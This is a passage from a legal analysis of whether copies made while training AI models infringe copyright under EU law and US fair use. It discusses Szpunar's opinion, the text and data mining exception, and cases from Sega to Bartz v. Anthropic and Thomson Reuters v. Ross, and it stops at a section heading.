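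Those views would partly help each side. The Advocate General thinks training involves reproduction, which favours owners, and he discusses both "stages prior to training and training per se". But the Court of Justice's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his opinion that the mining exception generally permits this use. He also thinks the three-step test doesn't call for a different result, which is a setback for owners who hoped to use that test to raise their lost sales.

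Article 5(1) plays a small part in Szpunar's analysis. His section on the relevant legislation quotes Articles 2 and 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive but not Article 5(1), and his headings on training name only the mining exception. This suggests that he saw an easier way to reach the same result, though it isn't a ruling against the temporary-copies argument.

His discussion of Gemini's answers says more about brief copies. To answer a question about the news, the chatbot fetches current pages from the web and composes a reply from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's machines may have to copy an article while they do this. Szpunar calls these "technical reproductions" and thinks that the law restricts some and leaves others free. According to the press release, two things matter:

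- whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping
- whether the answer merely relates the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

Neither depends on how long the copy lasts. A copy that exists for half a second can need permission if it leads to a close paraphrase, while a slower system that reports only facts may not need permission. This approach resembles both the lawful-use condition in Article 5(1) and the EFF's argument that a court should judge early copies by what they lead to. On Rijo's account, the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe.

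Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to this use. Szpunar rejected that argument. In his view, the permission that covers ordinary readers doesn't extend to chatbots.

The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who began deliberating in November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as "under deliberation". Since Szpunar thinks the training questions are hypothetical, the judgment may not answer them.

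### Scholars who deny that training is reproduction

Bonadio and colleagues, whose article Google funded, argue that training is not reproduction, though they say more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable. If it is reproduction, they rely on the text and data mining exception, even for what they call "temporary reproductions".

One of them, Giancarlo Frosio, is more specific in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post. He complains that lawyers treat training as a single act when it has at least five stages. In the first, developers collect, clean and tokenise the works, which leaves "ordinary copies on disks and in RAM". He writes that this stage looks very much like classic reproduction, but insists on keeping it separate from the trained model.

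With that concession, much of the disagreement disappears. Scholars who say that training isn't copying are mostly talking about the weights. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat copyright blog, is another example, arguing that a model's ability to reproduce a text doesn't prove that the model stores it. Scholars who say that training is copying are mostly talking about files. Verfassungsblog's contributor, for instance, meant the copying of works into a dataset. Both groups could be right about the same model. They only have to argue over the batch copy, and even there Frosio's first stage already includes copies in RAM.

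Another Advocate General, Nicholas Emiliou, strengthened the owners' argument on this point in his March 2026 opinion in a case involving Austro-Mechana (C-579/24), an Austrian society that manages reproduction rights in music. He thought that whether copies are incidental is in principle irrelevant to the reproduction right. The opinion isn't about AI and doesn't bind the court, but a developer would struggle to explain why batch copies should be different. The opinion doesn't weaken an argument under Article 5(1), which assumes that an incidental copy is a reproduction and then exempts it.

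Google's funding doesn't make Bonadio and colleagues wrong, and owners' organisations support research as well. A report on AI and copyright by the law professor Eleonora Rosati, announced in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026), is hosted by IFRRO, an international federation of bodies that license copying for authors and publishers. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, says that no stakeholder funds or instructs it. Its February opinion (European Copyright Society, 2025) took the middle position that the mining exceptions can cover some training operations but "certainly not all aspects or stages", from curating a dataset to generating an image. It called for a stage-by-stage analysis of whether a reproduction occurs and who is liable for it.

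### What the mining exception changes

Most developers don't need to win any of these arguments about brief copies, because Article 4 doesn't require copies to be transient or deleted by software. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4, which suggests that Article 4 applies to training.

| | Temporary-copies exception | General mining exception |
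|---|---|---|
| How long a copy may last | As long as the technical process needs it | As long as the mining needs it |
| How deletion happens | Automatically, if the copy is to count as transient | Any way the developer likes |
| Effect of an opt-out | None in the text | The exception no longer applies |
| Unlawful source | Defeats the exception, at least if the user knows | Defeats the exception |

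The stored dataset, which fails under Article 5(1), can therefore be lawful under Article 4. But Article 5(1) could still decide some cases.

**Opt-outs.** If the photographer validly opts out, a developer can no longer use Article 4 to store her lighthouse picture. But Article 5(1) contains no opt-out, so the developer might still stream the picture through memory. An opt-out under Article 4 only withdraws a permission to copy. It doesn't give the owner control over analysis, so the lawful-use condition could still be met. Owners would reply that this makes the opt-out useless against any developer with a fast enough connection. A court that has to read Article 5(1) strictly may well agree, though recital 9 would be an obstacle.

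A second case seems more likely to arise. A developer lawfully stored the picture in 2022, the photographer opted out in 2026, and the developer then wants to train a new model from the old dataset. The new run makes new batch copies after the opt-out. If Article 4 no longer covers those copies, the developer must rely on Article 5(1) for them, and would also have to justify keeping the stored file.

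Much depends on what counts as a valid opt-out. For works online, Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means as an example. Kneschke relied on the agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English. The Regional Court suggested that this could be enough if technology existed that could detect the opt-out. The appeal court disagreed. It held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not just detect it, and that Kneschke hadn't shown they could in 2021. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone on a site, and Google's own version of it. Szpunar also thinks terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. The appeal court's test and Szpunar's are compatible, but they may give different results for different years, because a language model can now easily interpret terms that no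 crawler could in 2021.

**Unlawful access.** Szpunar would deny the mining exception to developers who take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or who get around technical protection. After *Filmspeler*, the temporary-copies exception in Article 5(1) is unlikely to help them either. The word "obviously" means the mining exception might still cover a developer that downloads a reposted lighthouse image from an ordinary wallpaper site, without any sign that the repost was unauthorised.

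Under Article 4(2), a developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. German law makes explicit that the developer must then delete them. Deletion therefore matters under Article 4 too, but only once the mining no longer requires the copies, and it need not be automatic.

It is debatable when mining ends. A developer that has finished one model will usually want the dataset for the next, and training that model is also mining. If that is enough to justify keeping the copies, the limit has no effect, because there is always a next model. A court could instead require a specific project that needs the files. Article 3, on research, expressly lets organisations keep copies to verify their results. Article 4 has no such clause, which suggests that companies have less freedom to keep copies in case they prove useful. By that standard, LAION could probably have kept its pictures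 for longer than Stability, although of the two only LAION says it deleted them.

Member states had until June 2021 to adopt the text and data mining exceptions. A developer that copied works in a member state before that state adopted them can't rely on Article 4 for those copies, and may have few arguments left except that the copies were temporary.

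## Intermediate copies in American fair use before generative AI

In the United States, a developer that stores the lighthouse photograph without a licence will usually have to rely on fair use. The most useful precedents predate image generators and concern game consoles, search engines, plagiarism-detection software and libraries. In each of them, someone copied whole works as a step toward another goal.

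In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) rejected, for the Ninth Circuit, the games company Accolade's argument that an intermediate copy infringes only if the finished product is substantially similar to the original. He reasoned that the statute gives owners the right to reproduce their works and doesn't distinguish between copies by the stage of a project at which someone makes them. An intermediate copy is therefore prima facie infringement, meaning that the owner wins unless the copier has a defence. If a developer shows that its model never produces anything like the photographer's lighthouse, that helps it to argue fair use, but it still needs the defence.

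Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists the four factors, and an intermediate copy raises a different problem under each:

1. **The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.** Courts ask whether the use is transformative. With an intermediate copy, they also have to choose between its immediate purpose, such as studying a program, and the product that the copier eventually sells.
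2. **The nature of the work.** Creative works get more protection than factual or functional ones. It can also matter whether anyone could reach the unprotected parts of the work without copying it.
3. **The amount taken.** Intermediate copies are usually complete, so this factor tends to start against the copier.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** Hardly anyone would buy an intermediate copy in place of the original, so the parties argue about the harm done by whatever the copy leads to, and about lost licence fees.

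The list doesn't mention how long a copy lasts.

### Copying software to learn how it works

Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a licence, but Sega would have insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Accolade instead bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, converted the cartridges' machine-readable code into human-readable form, and printed it out. Its engineers annotated the printouts, loaded the code back into a computer and experimented with it. They wrote a manual describing the console's requirements, which Accolade used to adapt its own games. The only Sega code in those games was a file of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

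Reinhardt found that three of the four fair use factors favoured Accolade. On the purpose of the use, he separated Accolade's direct use of the code, to study the console's requirements, from its eventual aim of selling games, and called the commercial side of the copying "of minimal significance". On the nature of the work, he observed that people can learn an accounting system by reading a textbook but can't read object code, so they have to copy it to find the parts that copyright doesn't protect. On the market, he thought that customers might easily buy both companies' games, and that Sega had no right to shut out competitors. The remaining factor, the amount taken, counted slightly against Accolade.

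He concluded that taking a program apart in this way is fair use if it is the only means of reaching the program's unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. His conclusion did not depend on whether Accolade had shredded the printouts.

The Federal Circuit had taken the same view of intermediate copying about a month earlier, in Atari's dispute with Nintendo. According to Digital Law Online, when people can't understand a work's ideas without intermediate copying, the work's nature "supports a fair use". Atari still lost its fair use argument because it had no authorised copy to work from, whereas Accolade had bought its cartridges.

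In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied the software inside Sony's PlayStation so that it could write a program for playing PlayStation games on a personal computer. Sony objected that another method would have required fewer copies. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because it would have forced engineers to work less efficiently just to make fewer copies. An AI developer could use the same reasoning against a copyright owner who complains that a work went through the GPU three times instead of once.

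A developer could also argue, correctly, that the patterns in 2.3 billion pictures are as inaccessible to the human eye as object code, since measuring them requires software that has to copy the pictures. But Reinhardt gave Sega's programs less protection than traditional literary works because they contained functional elements that people couldn't examine without copying. A photograph of a lighthouse is a creative work, and people can see everything in it without copying it.

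### Downloading pictures and deleting them

The facts of *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* are close to what LAION did. Arriba ran an image search engine. Its software downloaded full-size pictures from the web, made low-resolution thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size copies. Leslie Kelly, a photographer, sued because thirty-five of the pictures were his.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation*, Judge Nelson (2003) held that copying Kelly's photographs to make and use thumbnails was fair use. He mentions that Arriba's software deleted the full-size copies, but not when he applies the fair use factors. The use was transformative because Kelly made his photographs for people to look at, while Arriba's thumbnails helped people find images online. The photographs were creative, which counted slightly in Kelly's favour. Arriba had copied them whole, but users would have had trouble recognising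 partial images, so the amount taken favoured neither side. The thumbnails didn't hurt Kelly's sales because the images became blurry when enlarged.

Deleting the originals may have helped Arriba indirectly. Nelson reasoned that anyone who wanted a clear, full-size picture would still have to visit Kelly's site. That reasoning would have been less convincing if Arriba had kept the originals where users could open them, though an archive closed to users would have met the concern just as well. Nelson also wrote that the amount taken doesn't count against someone who copies only what the intended use requires. Arriba didn't need the originals once it had the thumbnails, so if it had kept them, Kelly could have questioned why.

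Nelson judged the brief download by the thumbnails it led to, rather than analysing it separately. The EFF thinks courts should treat training copies the same way.

### Archives that nobody deleted

Three later cases concerned whether someone could keep complete copies indefinitely. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), students sued the company behind Turnitin, which stores student essays and compares new ones against them. The Fourth Circuit held that this was fair use. Turnitin couldn't have deleted the essays promptly, because it needed them to check later submissions for plagiarism.

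In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had digitised their collections so that people could search the full text. A search showed which pages contained a word, but not the pages themselves. The Second Circuit called the searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use". The authors objected that the libraries kept copies in four places, but the court accepted that these were reasonably necessary. The court didn't consider it transformative to give people with print disabilities access to whole books, but found this use fair because publishers served those readers so poorly.

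A year later, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the same court approved Google's scanning of millions of library books for a search service that displays short snippets. It stressed that Google "does not reveal that digital copy to the public". The authors argued that hackers might steal the scans. The judges thought this risk could matter in principle but were satisfied with Google's security.

| Case | Intermediate copies | Kept or deleted | Main reason the use was fair |
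|---|---|---|---|
| Sega | Code of three games | Printed, annotated and reused | Accolade couldn't learn the console's requirements otherwise |
| Connectix | PlayStation software | Made no difference to the ruling | Connectix needed to study functional elements |
| Kelly | Full-size photographs | Deleted by software | The thumbnails helped people find pictures and didn't replace them |
| iParadigms | Student essays | Kept | Turnitin compared the essays and didn't offer them as reading |
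| HathiTrust | Whole books | Kept | Searching a book is different from reading it |
| Google | Whole books | Kept | Snippets gave information about a book without replacing it |

The courts decided all six cases on the purpose of the copying. Deletion can still help a copier's defense by making its account of its purpose more believable and leaving nothing for hackers to steal. But under these precedents, a developer that keeps its dataset under good security isn't much worse off than one that deletes it.

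How the copier obtained the works may matter more than whether it deleted the copies. Accolade had bought the game cartridges it copied, and *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (Desai and Riedl, 2024) points out that Google helped libraries copy books they already owned. A developer that trains on pirated books has no such lawful source, even if it deletes the books afterwards.

### The theory of non-expressive use

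The law professor Matthew Sag has offered a general explanation for these results since 2009. As Sag, in *Non-Expressive Use*, puts it, the law should generally permit "machines that read for us, rather than to us". The fuller argument in Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, has roughly five steps:

1. Copyright protects original expression, such as an author's wording, but not facts, ideas or functions.
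2. The owner's rights are essentially rights to control how that expression reaches the public.
3. A copy that only a machine processes doesn't communicate the expression to anyone.
4. Such a copy therefore can't replace the original for any reader or viewer.
5. Fair use exists to permit copying that doesn't threaten the owner's interest in communicating the work, so it should normally cover these copies.

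The first step is settled law, but the second is easier to dispute. Part of Sag's evidence is that judges compare two works from the standpoint of an ordinary audience and generally don't base a finding of infringement on unpublished drafts. Some of the owner's rights, such as the right to perform a work, expressly cover only public acts. But Congress put no such limit on the reproduction right, and Reinhardt held that private, intermediate copies can infringe it. This doesn't defeat Sag's theory, because he accepts that storing a training dataset involves the reproduction right and is arguing about when courts should excuse the copying.

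The theory also fits some cases that copiers lost. In 2013 a New York court ruled for the Associated Press against Meltwater, the press-monitoring company from the European litigation, because the extracts it gave subscribers were too long. The Associated Press hadn't challenged the copying behind Meltwater's statistics on news coverage, which the judge called "an entirely separate service". In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled for Fox News against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and let customers watch ten-minute clips. A lower court had found that copying the broadcasts for search was fair use, and Fox News didn't appeal that finding. A company can therefore be allowed to keep a recording for its search index but not to play it to customers.

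Sag applies the theory of non-expressive use to generative AI as long as a model doesn't ordinarily reproduce the expression in its training data. If the model memorises a particular work, he accepts that training on that work doesn't count as non-expressive use.

Sag's argument doesn't depend on deletion. He thinks developers have good technical reasons to keep a "semipermanent local copy" of the training data. They need it to remove duplicates, screen out toxic material, retrain the model and check its performance. Some of this protects copyright owners. A model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in the dataset, and it is hard to find duplicates without storing the pictures. A developer that deleted everything immediately would also find it harder to check whether its model was reproducing the originals.

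### Learning from the expression itself

In most of the older cases, the copier wanted something other than the author's creative choices. Accolade, for example, wanted technical specifications. Brauneis objects that developers of image generators want the creative choices themselves.

Sag compared a coffee cup generated by Stable Diffusion with pictures from the model's training data. He found that it was a generic white cup that didn't closely resemble any of them, and he takes this as evidence that the model learned what cups have in common. Brauneis searched LAION-5B for "cup" and found, among other things, an impressionist oil painting, a "coffee dragon" and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup, with captions that named the artists. Captions in LAION's datasets also describe colours, textures and schools of art, and developers keep these descriptions so that customers can ask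 for those qualities. "Stock" was the most common word, apart from articles and prepositions, in the captions of an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million pictures.

Brauneis seems right about what the models learn. A developer interested only in what cups look like could have used plain photographs of cups. The legal consequence is less obvious because, as he acknowledges, copyright doesn't protect a single stylistic choice.

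Some earlier copiers also relied on expression. Turnitin uses the exact wording of student essays to detect plagiarism, yet the Fourth Circuit called its use "completely unrelated to expressive content". A machine's reliance on an author's wording therefore can't be enough to defeat fair use. The more important difference between Turnitin and generative AI is that Turnitin doesn't write essays.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright at each stage of building and using a model, accepts Sag's theory for uses such as plagiarism detection, which don't compete with authors, but rejects it as a blanket defence of models that can generate expressive works. In a comment to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, Ben Sobel calls the second group "market-encroaching" uses and argues that they are not clearly fair.

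Developers can cite *Sega* in response. Reinhardt distinguished taking over the market for a particular work from merely entering "the market for works of the same type". Accolade did the latter, and he thought the law should encourage it. On this reasoning, competition from new pictures does not count as harm to the photographer unless they copy hers.

But Accolade's programmers had created most of their games for other machines before adapting them to Sega's, and Reinhardt saw no evidence that the company wanted to avoid doing its own creative work. An image generator gets its ability to make pictures from the pictures its developer copied, and it can make far more pictures than any games company could make games. Sag admits that a court might find it unfair to extract unprotected material systematically and use it in a way that undermines the incentive to create new works. He worries that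 such a finding would blur the line between copyright and unfair competition. His concern is reasonable, since copyright normally lets people compete using the ideas in each other's works.

### Texaco's photocopies and Warhol's portrait

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at the oil company photocopied journal articles to read later. Texaco used the photocopies only as a step in its research and didn't sell them, but the Second Circuit held that the copying was not fair use. The scientists wanted the copies for the same reason anyone wants a journal article, to have it on hand when they need it, and publishers had a workable way to license photocopies.

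Sag's account fits *Texaco* because people read the copies. He considers the case a problem for broader theories of "fair learning", which treat copying in order to learn as fair in itself. Prompt deletion probably would not have changed the outcome, because if the scientists had shredded each article after reading it, they would still have used it as readers do.

Copyright owners also cite *Texaco* to show that lost licence fees can count as market harm. Developers respond by citing *HathiTrust*, in which the same court held that lost fees count only if the use "serves as a substitute for the original". The two decisions are compatible, because a photocopied article can replace a purchased one, while a search index doesn't replace a book. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in an October 2026 brief in the litigation against OpenAI that a robust market for AI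 training licences now exists. If *HathiTrust* is right, owners must also show that training or its results replace their works.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a finished picture, not an intermediate copy. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to a magazine publisher. The Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because she also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. A new style or meaning wasn't enough to make the use transformative. Courts must weigh how much the purpose of the use differs from that of the original against the commercial nature of the use.

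The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older decisions that AI developers rely on. Sag thinks *Warhol* supports his theory, because it links transformative use to whether the new use is likely to replace the original. Sag's reading is more convincing for search engines and plagiarism detectors, because their purposes are very different from those of the authors they copy.

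Image generators are a harder case because the result may depend on which purpose a court examines. The developer copies a photograph to measure its patterns, which is not the photographer's purpose, but the finished generator and the photographer both supply pictures to people who need them. Judge Reinhardt focused on the direct use of Sega's code in 1992. *Warhol* gives copyright owners a better argument than they had then for focusing on what the generator is for, although the justices weren't considering copies that the public never sees.

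A fair use defence can depend heavily on the original work's purpose. In an example from Lemley and Casey, a company trains a car to recognise stop signs using holiday photographs that happen to include them. Brauneis thinks the company has a reasonably strong fair use defence, because the photographers had no such use in mind and lose no sales. He would reject the defence if the company instead copied pictures that a competitor had taken specially to train such systems. In both versions only a machine reads the pictures, and the company could delete them equally quickly. The Third Circuit gave similar weight to competing purposes in September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), when it rejected a fair use defence from a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial material.

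## Deleted and kept copies in the American AI cases

Deleting an infringing copy doesn't undo the infringement, which was complete as soon as the copy existed. Keeping the copy isn't a new infringement, because the Copyright Act restricts making copies, not possessing them. But deletion can affect whether a judge considers the copying fair, how much an infringer has to pay, and what each side can prove.

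### Damages, deadlines and evidence

An owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that made fifty copies of one photograph owes a single award, even after deleting all fifty. Prompt deletion might persuade a court to choose a lower figure in the range. It also leaves no infringing copies for a judge to order destroyed under section 503.

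Deletion probably matters more for the time limit for suing. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue over each infringing act. A developer that trains a new model on a five-year-old dataset makes new copies and exposes itself to new claims, which it would have avoided by deleting the dataset.

Deleting files can also harm a developer's case. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence. If a party destroys electronic files to keep them from its opponent, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge tell jurors to presume that the files were unfavourable. Because the developer must prove fair use, missing records can weaken its defence even if it deleted them innocently.

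The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report advised judges deciding fair use to identify each act of copying but also to consider the overall use, because datasets are compiled for a further purpose. The Office thought that training on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, depending on what the model is for. It said that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer without deciding the case. It also accepted that a large volume of competing AI output could harm the market for the originals, even if none of it copied them. Deleting the files does not by itself answer any of these points.

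The following month, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether to judge a developer's downloads separately from the training they led to.

### Anthropic's paper books and pirated files

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, for copying their books. In his *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company acquired the books.

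In early 2021, a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company later took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, knowing that both were pirate libraries. From 2024 it also spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Files from all these sources went into a central "research library".

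For each training run, engineers chose sets of books from this library. They made a working copy of each book, then a copy cleaned of headers and page numbers, then a tokenised copy, which the system copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate how many copies it had made.

Anthropic argued that all this copying had one use, training language models. Alsup found more than one and judged each separately.

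| Copies | Kept or deleted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for training particular models | Made no difference to the ruling | Fair, because training was highly transformative |
| Scans of purchased books | Scans kept, paper destroyed | Fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy |
| Pirated files in the central library | Kept, including books Anthropic no longer meant to train on | Not fair |
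| Copies that engineers made from the library for other purposes | Anthropic gave no proper account of them | Undecided |

Because Alsup judged copies by their use, the same pirated novel could be an infringing file in the library and the source of a fair copy in the training set. He also assumed in the authors' favour that the finished models had memorised their books almost word for word, but still found the training fair because software kept any infringing output from reaching Claude's users.

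Discarding the paper books after scanning them helped Anthropic more than any other deletion. Anthropic had bought the right to keep one copy of each book, and after scanning it still had one, in a form that was easier to store and search. If it had kept the paper too, it would have had two copies after paying for one. Judge Alsup didn't object to Anthropic keeping the scans indefinitely.

Alsup objected to Anthropic keeping the pirated files. Anthropic had planned to "store everything forever", and wrote in an internal document that there was "no compelling reason to delete a book", even one it would never use for training. Alsup took this as evidence that Anthropic had acquired the files to build a general-purpose library, with training as only one of its possible uses. At the hearing, Anthropic accepted that a fair use wouldn't excuse someone who kept pirated copies for other purposes.

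Anthropic also cited the older cases on intermediate copies. Alsup answered that Accolade, in *Sega*, had bought its game cartridges before copying them, and that the Ninth Circuit had never treated someone's first copy as an intermediate one. He contrasted Anthropic, which kept its library, with the search engine in *Kelly*, which promptly deleted its full-size copies. He also thought that training, unlike Turnitin's plagiarism checking, doesn't inherently require permanent copies.

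### If Anthropic had deleted the books at once

Alsup rejected the argument, suggested by this reasoning, that Anthropic might have won if it had deleted the pirated books straight after training on them. He wrote that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop", and that pirating a book that is otherwise available is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copier trains on it at once and then discards it.

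Alsup's remark is the clearest judicial statement against the argument from deletion, but it isn't a holding. He wrote that he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had kept its copies. He also limited the remark to works people could have bought or borrowed, and distinguished *Perfect 10*, in which Google had indexed pirated pictures only incidentally while indexing the whole web.

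The remark is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his reasoning. If courts must judge a copy by what the copier does with it, then a file used only for training and then deleted has only a transformative use. Alsup answers that a developer could hardly ever show that it needed a pirated copy when it could have bought one. This is a good reason to hold Anthropic liable for not paying for books sold in shops, but a weaker reason for liability when nobody sells the work.

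The photographer's lighthouse picture falls between the pirated and the purchased books. Anyone can view it free on her website, so a developer that downloads it there isn't using a pirated source. But the developer hasn't bought a copy, so it has nothing like Anthropic's right to keep the books it purchased. If the developer stores the picture for one training run and then deletes it, it can plausibly describe the storage as part of training. If it keeps the picture indefinitely in case it proves useful, it is building the kind of library that Alsup condemned. Deletion probably helps a developer most with works like this, which are free to view but not for sale.

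### What the settlement destroys

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. He noted that Anthropic's later purchase of a book it had pirated would not cancel its liability but might affect the damages. In July 2025 he let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September.

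The class covered about 482,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files, mainly because many files were duplicates and owners had to have registered their copyright in time. Each work therefore brought about $3,100 before legal fees, around four times the statutory minimum but only 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion.

Under the agreement, Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. This requirement covers book files and doesn't oblige the company to withdraw a model. It is subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence, so other lawsuits could require Anthropic to keep the files.

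The settlement shows how expensive an undeleted library can be, since Anthropic had won on training and was paying for the files it had collected. The catalogues downloaded with those files listed titles, authors and ISBNs, which also made it easier to work out whose books the company had taken. The settlement doesn't establish, however, that deletion would have protected Anthropic.

### Meta's downloads, judged by their purpose

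Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in San Francisco, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued over books that Meta downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers before turning to these libraries.

The authors wanted Chhabria to judge the downloads separately from the training. He refused, reasoning that Meta downloaded the books to train Llama and that he had to consider the downloads in light of that highly transformative purpose. Starting with unauthorised copies didn't automatically defeat Meta's defence. The pirate source could still matter, for example if Meta's downloading had helped the pirate sites to operate, but the authors had produced no evidence that it had. He postponed a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while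 downloading them.

This is essentially the EFF's approach. It makes prompt deletion less important, because the purpose of the download protects it. Alsup's approach gives a developer more reason to delete, but his remark about pirated copies would remove most of the benefit.

The difference may partly reflect the evidence. Alsup had documents about a permanent library for all sorts of uses, while Chhabria regarded the downloads before him as a step towards training. A developer with internal messages like Anthropic's might have struggled before Chhabria too. But the judges also seem to disagree on principle, since Alsup specifically rejected the idea that an impressive final product excuses every step behind it.

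They also disagreed about competition. Alsup compared authors' fears of competing AI books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected that comparison because one model can produce an enormous number of books in the time a person needs to write one. He thought this kind of market dilution could be a winning argument, but the authors presented little evidence of it, so Meta won. His ruling covered only those thirteen authors, and he warned that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

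### What Ross copied

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first decision by a federal appeals court on copying works to train AI. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, decided it on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. It competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service.

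Anyone may copy judges' opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes that Westlaw's editors write, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves, Ross hired another company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which LegalEase graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then converted the memos into a machine-readable format.

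Ross's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them one by one and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could deny the copying. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions.

Ross defended itself much as image-model developers do. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, Ross told the trial court that it had turned the headnotes into "numerical data" that its users never saw. Its product displayed only public judgments. The copies were intermediate in the ordinary sense, and nobody alleged that the search engine showed a customer a headnote.

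In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Judge Bibas left fair use for a jury in 2023, but he revised that decision in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Matthew Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), complained that Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from Turnitin's or Google's. The closest explanation Sag could find was that Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw.

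### Why the intermediate step didn't help

The Third Circuit centred its reasoning on that similarity. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves accepted that using headnotes to train a program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross trained the program for its research platform, which, like Westlaw's headnotes, helped lawyers find relevant law. She called the use "minimally transformative at best".

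The appeal judges held that an intermediate step doesn't give the copying a new purpose if the copier uses the result to do the same job as the original. A developer who does this can't defend the copying by pointing to the machine processing between the copied work and the customer. The judges didn't hold that intermediate copies always need a licence.

The reverse-engineering cases, from *Sega* onwards, didn't help Ross because copying was necessary in those cases and Ross hadn't needed the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross already had about ten million public judgments from which it could have written its questions, but used the headnotes because that was faster. Brinsa quotes the court's answer: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

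The Google Books decision didn't help Ross either. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead readers to buy one. But Ross priced its product in line with Westlaw's and ran advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched to Ross.

Ross copied only 2,243 headnotes, about 0.008% of Westlaw's 28 million. But the judges said that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. They thought that the headnotes' largely factual nature slightly favoured Ross, but that the likely harm to Westlaw's market favoured Thomson Reuters.

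None of these reasons depends on how long Ross or LegalEase kept the headnotes. Even if LegalEase had deleted each headnote as soon as it had written the question, Ross would still have used Westlaw's work to train a substitute for Westlaw.

Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely read, had urged the court to define purpose more narrowly, so that a use with a distinct purpose would win on the first factor even if the two companies were in similar businesses. Teaching a program which passages answer a question would then count as a different purpose from summarising the law for a lawyer. The argument is sensible, since Accolade and Sega were in the same business too. It is weaker on Ross's facts, because the program learned to do for lawyers what the headnotes already did. Authors Alliance later called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third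 Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

### What Ross leaves open for generative models

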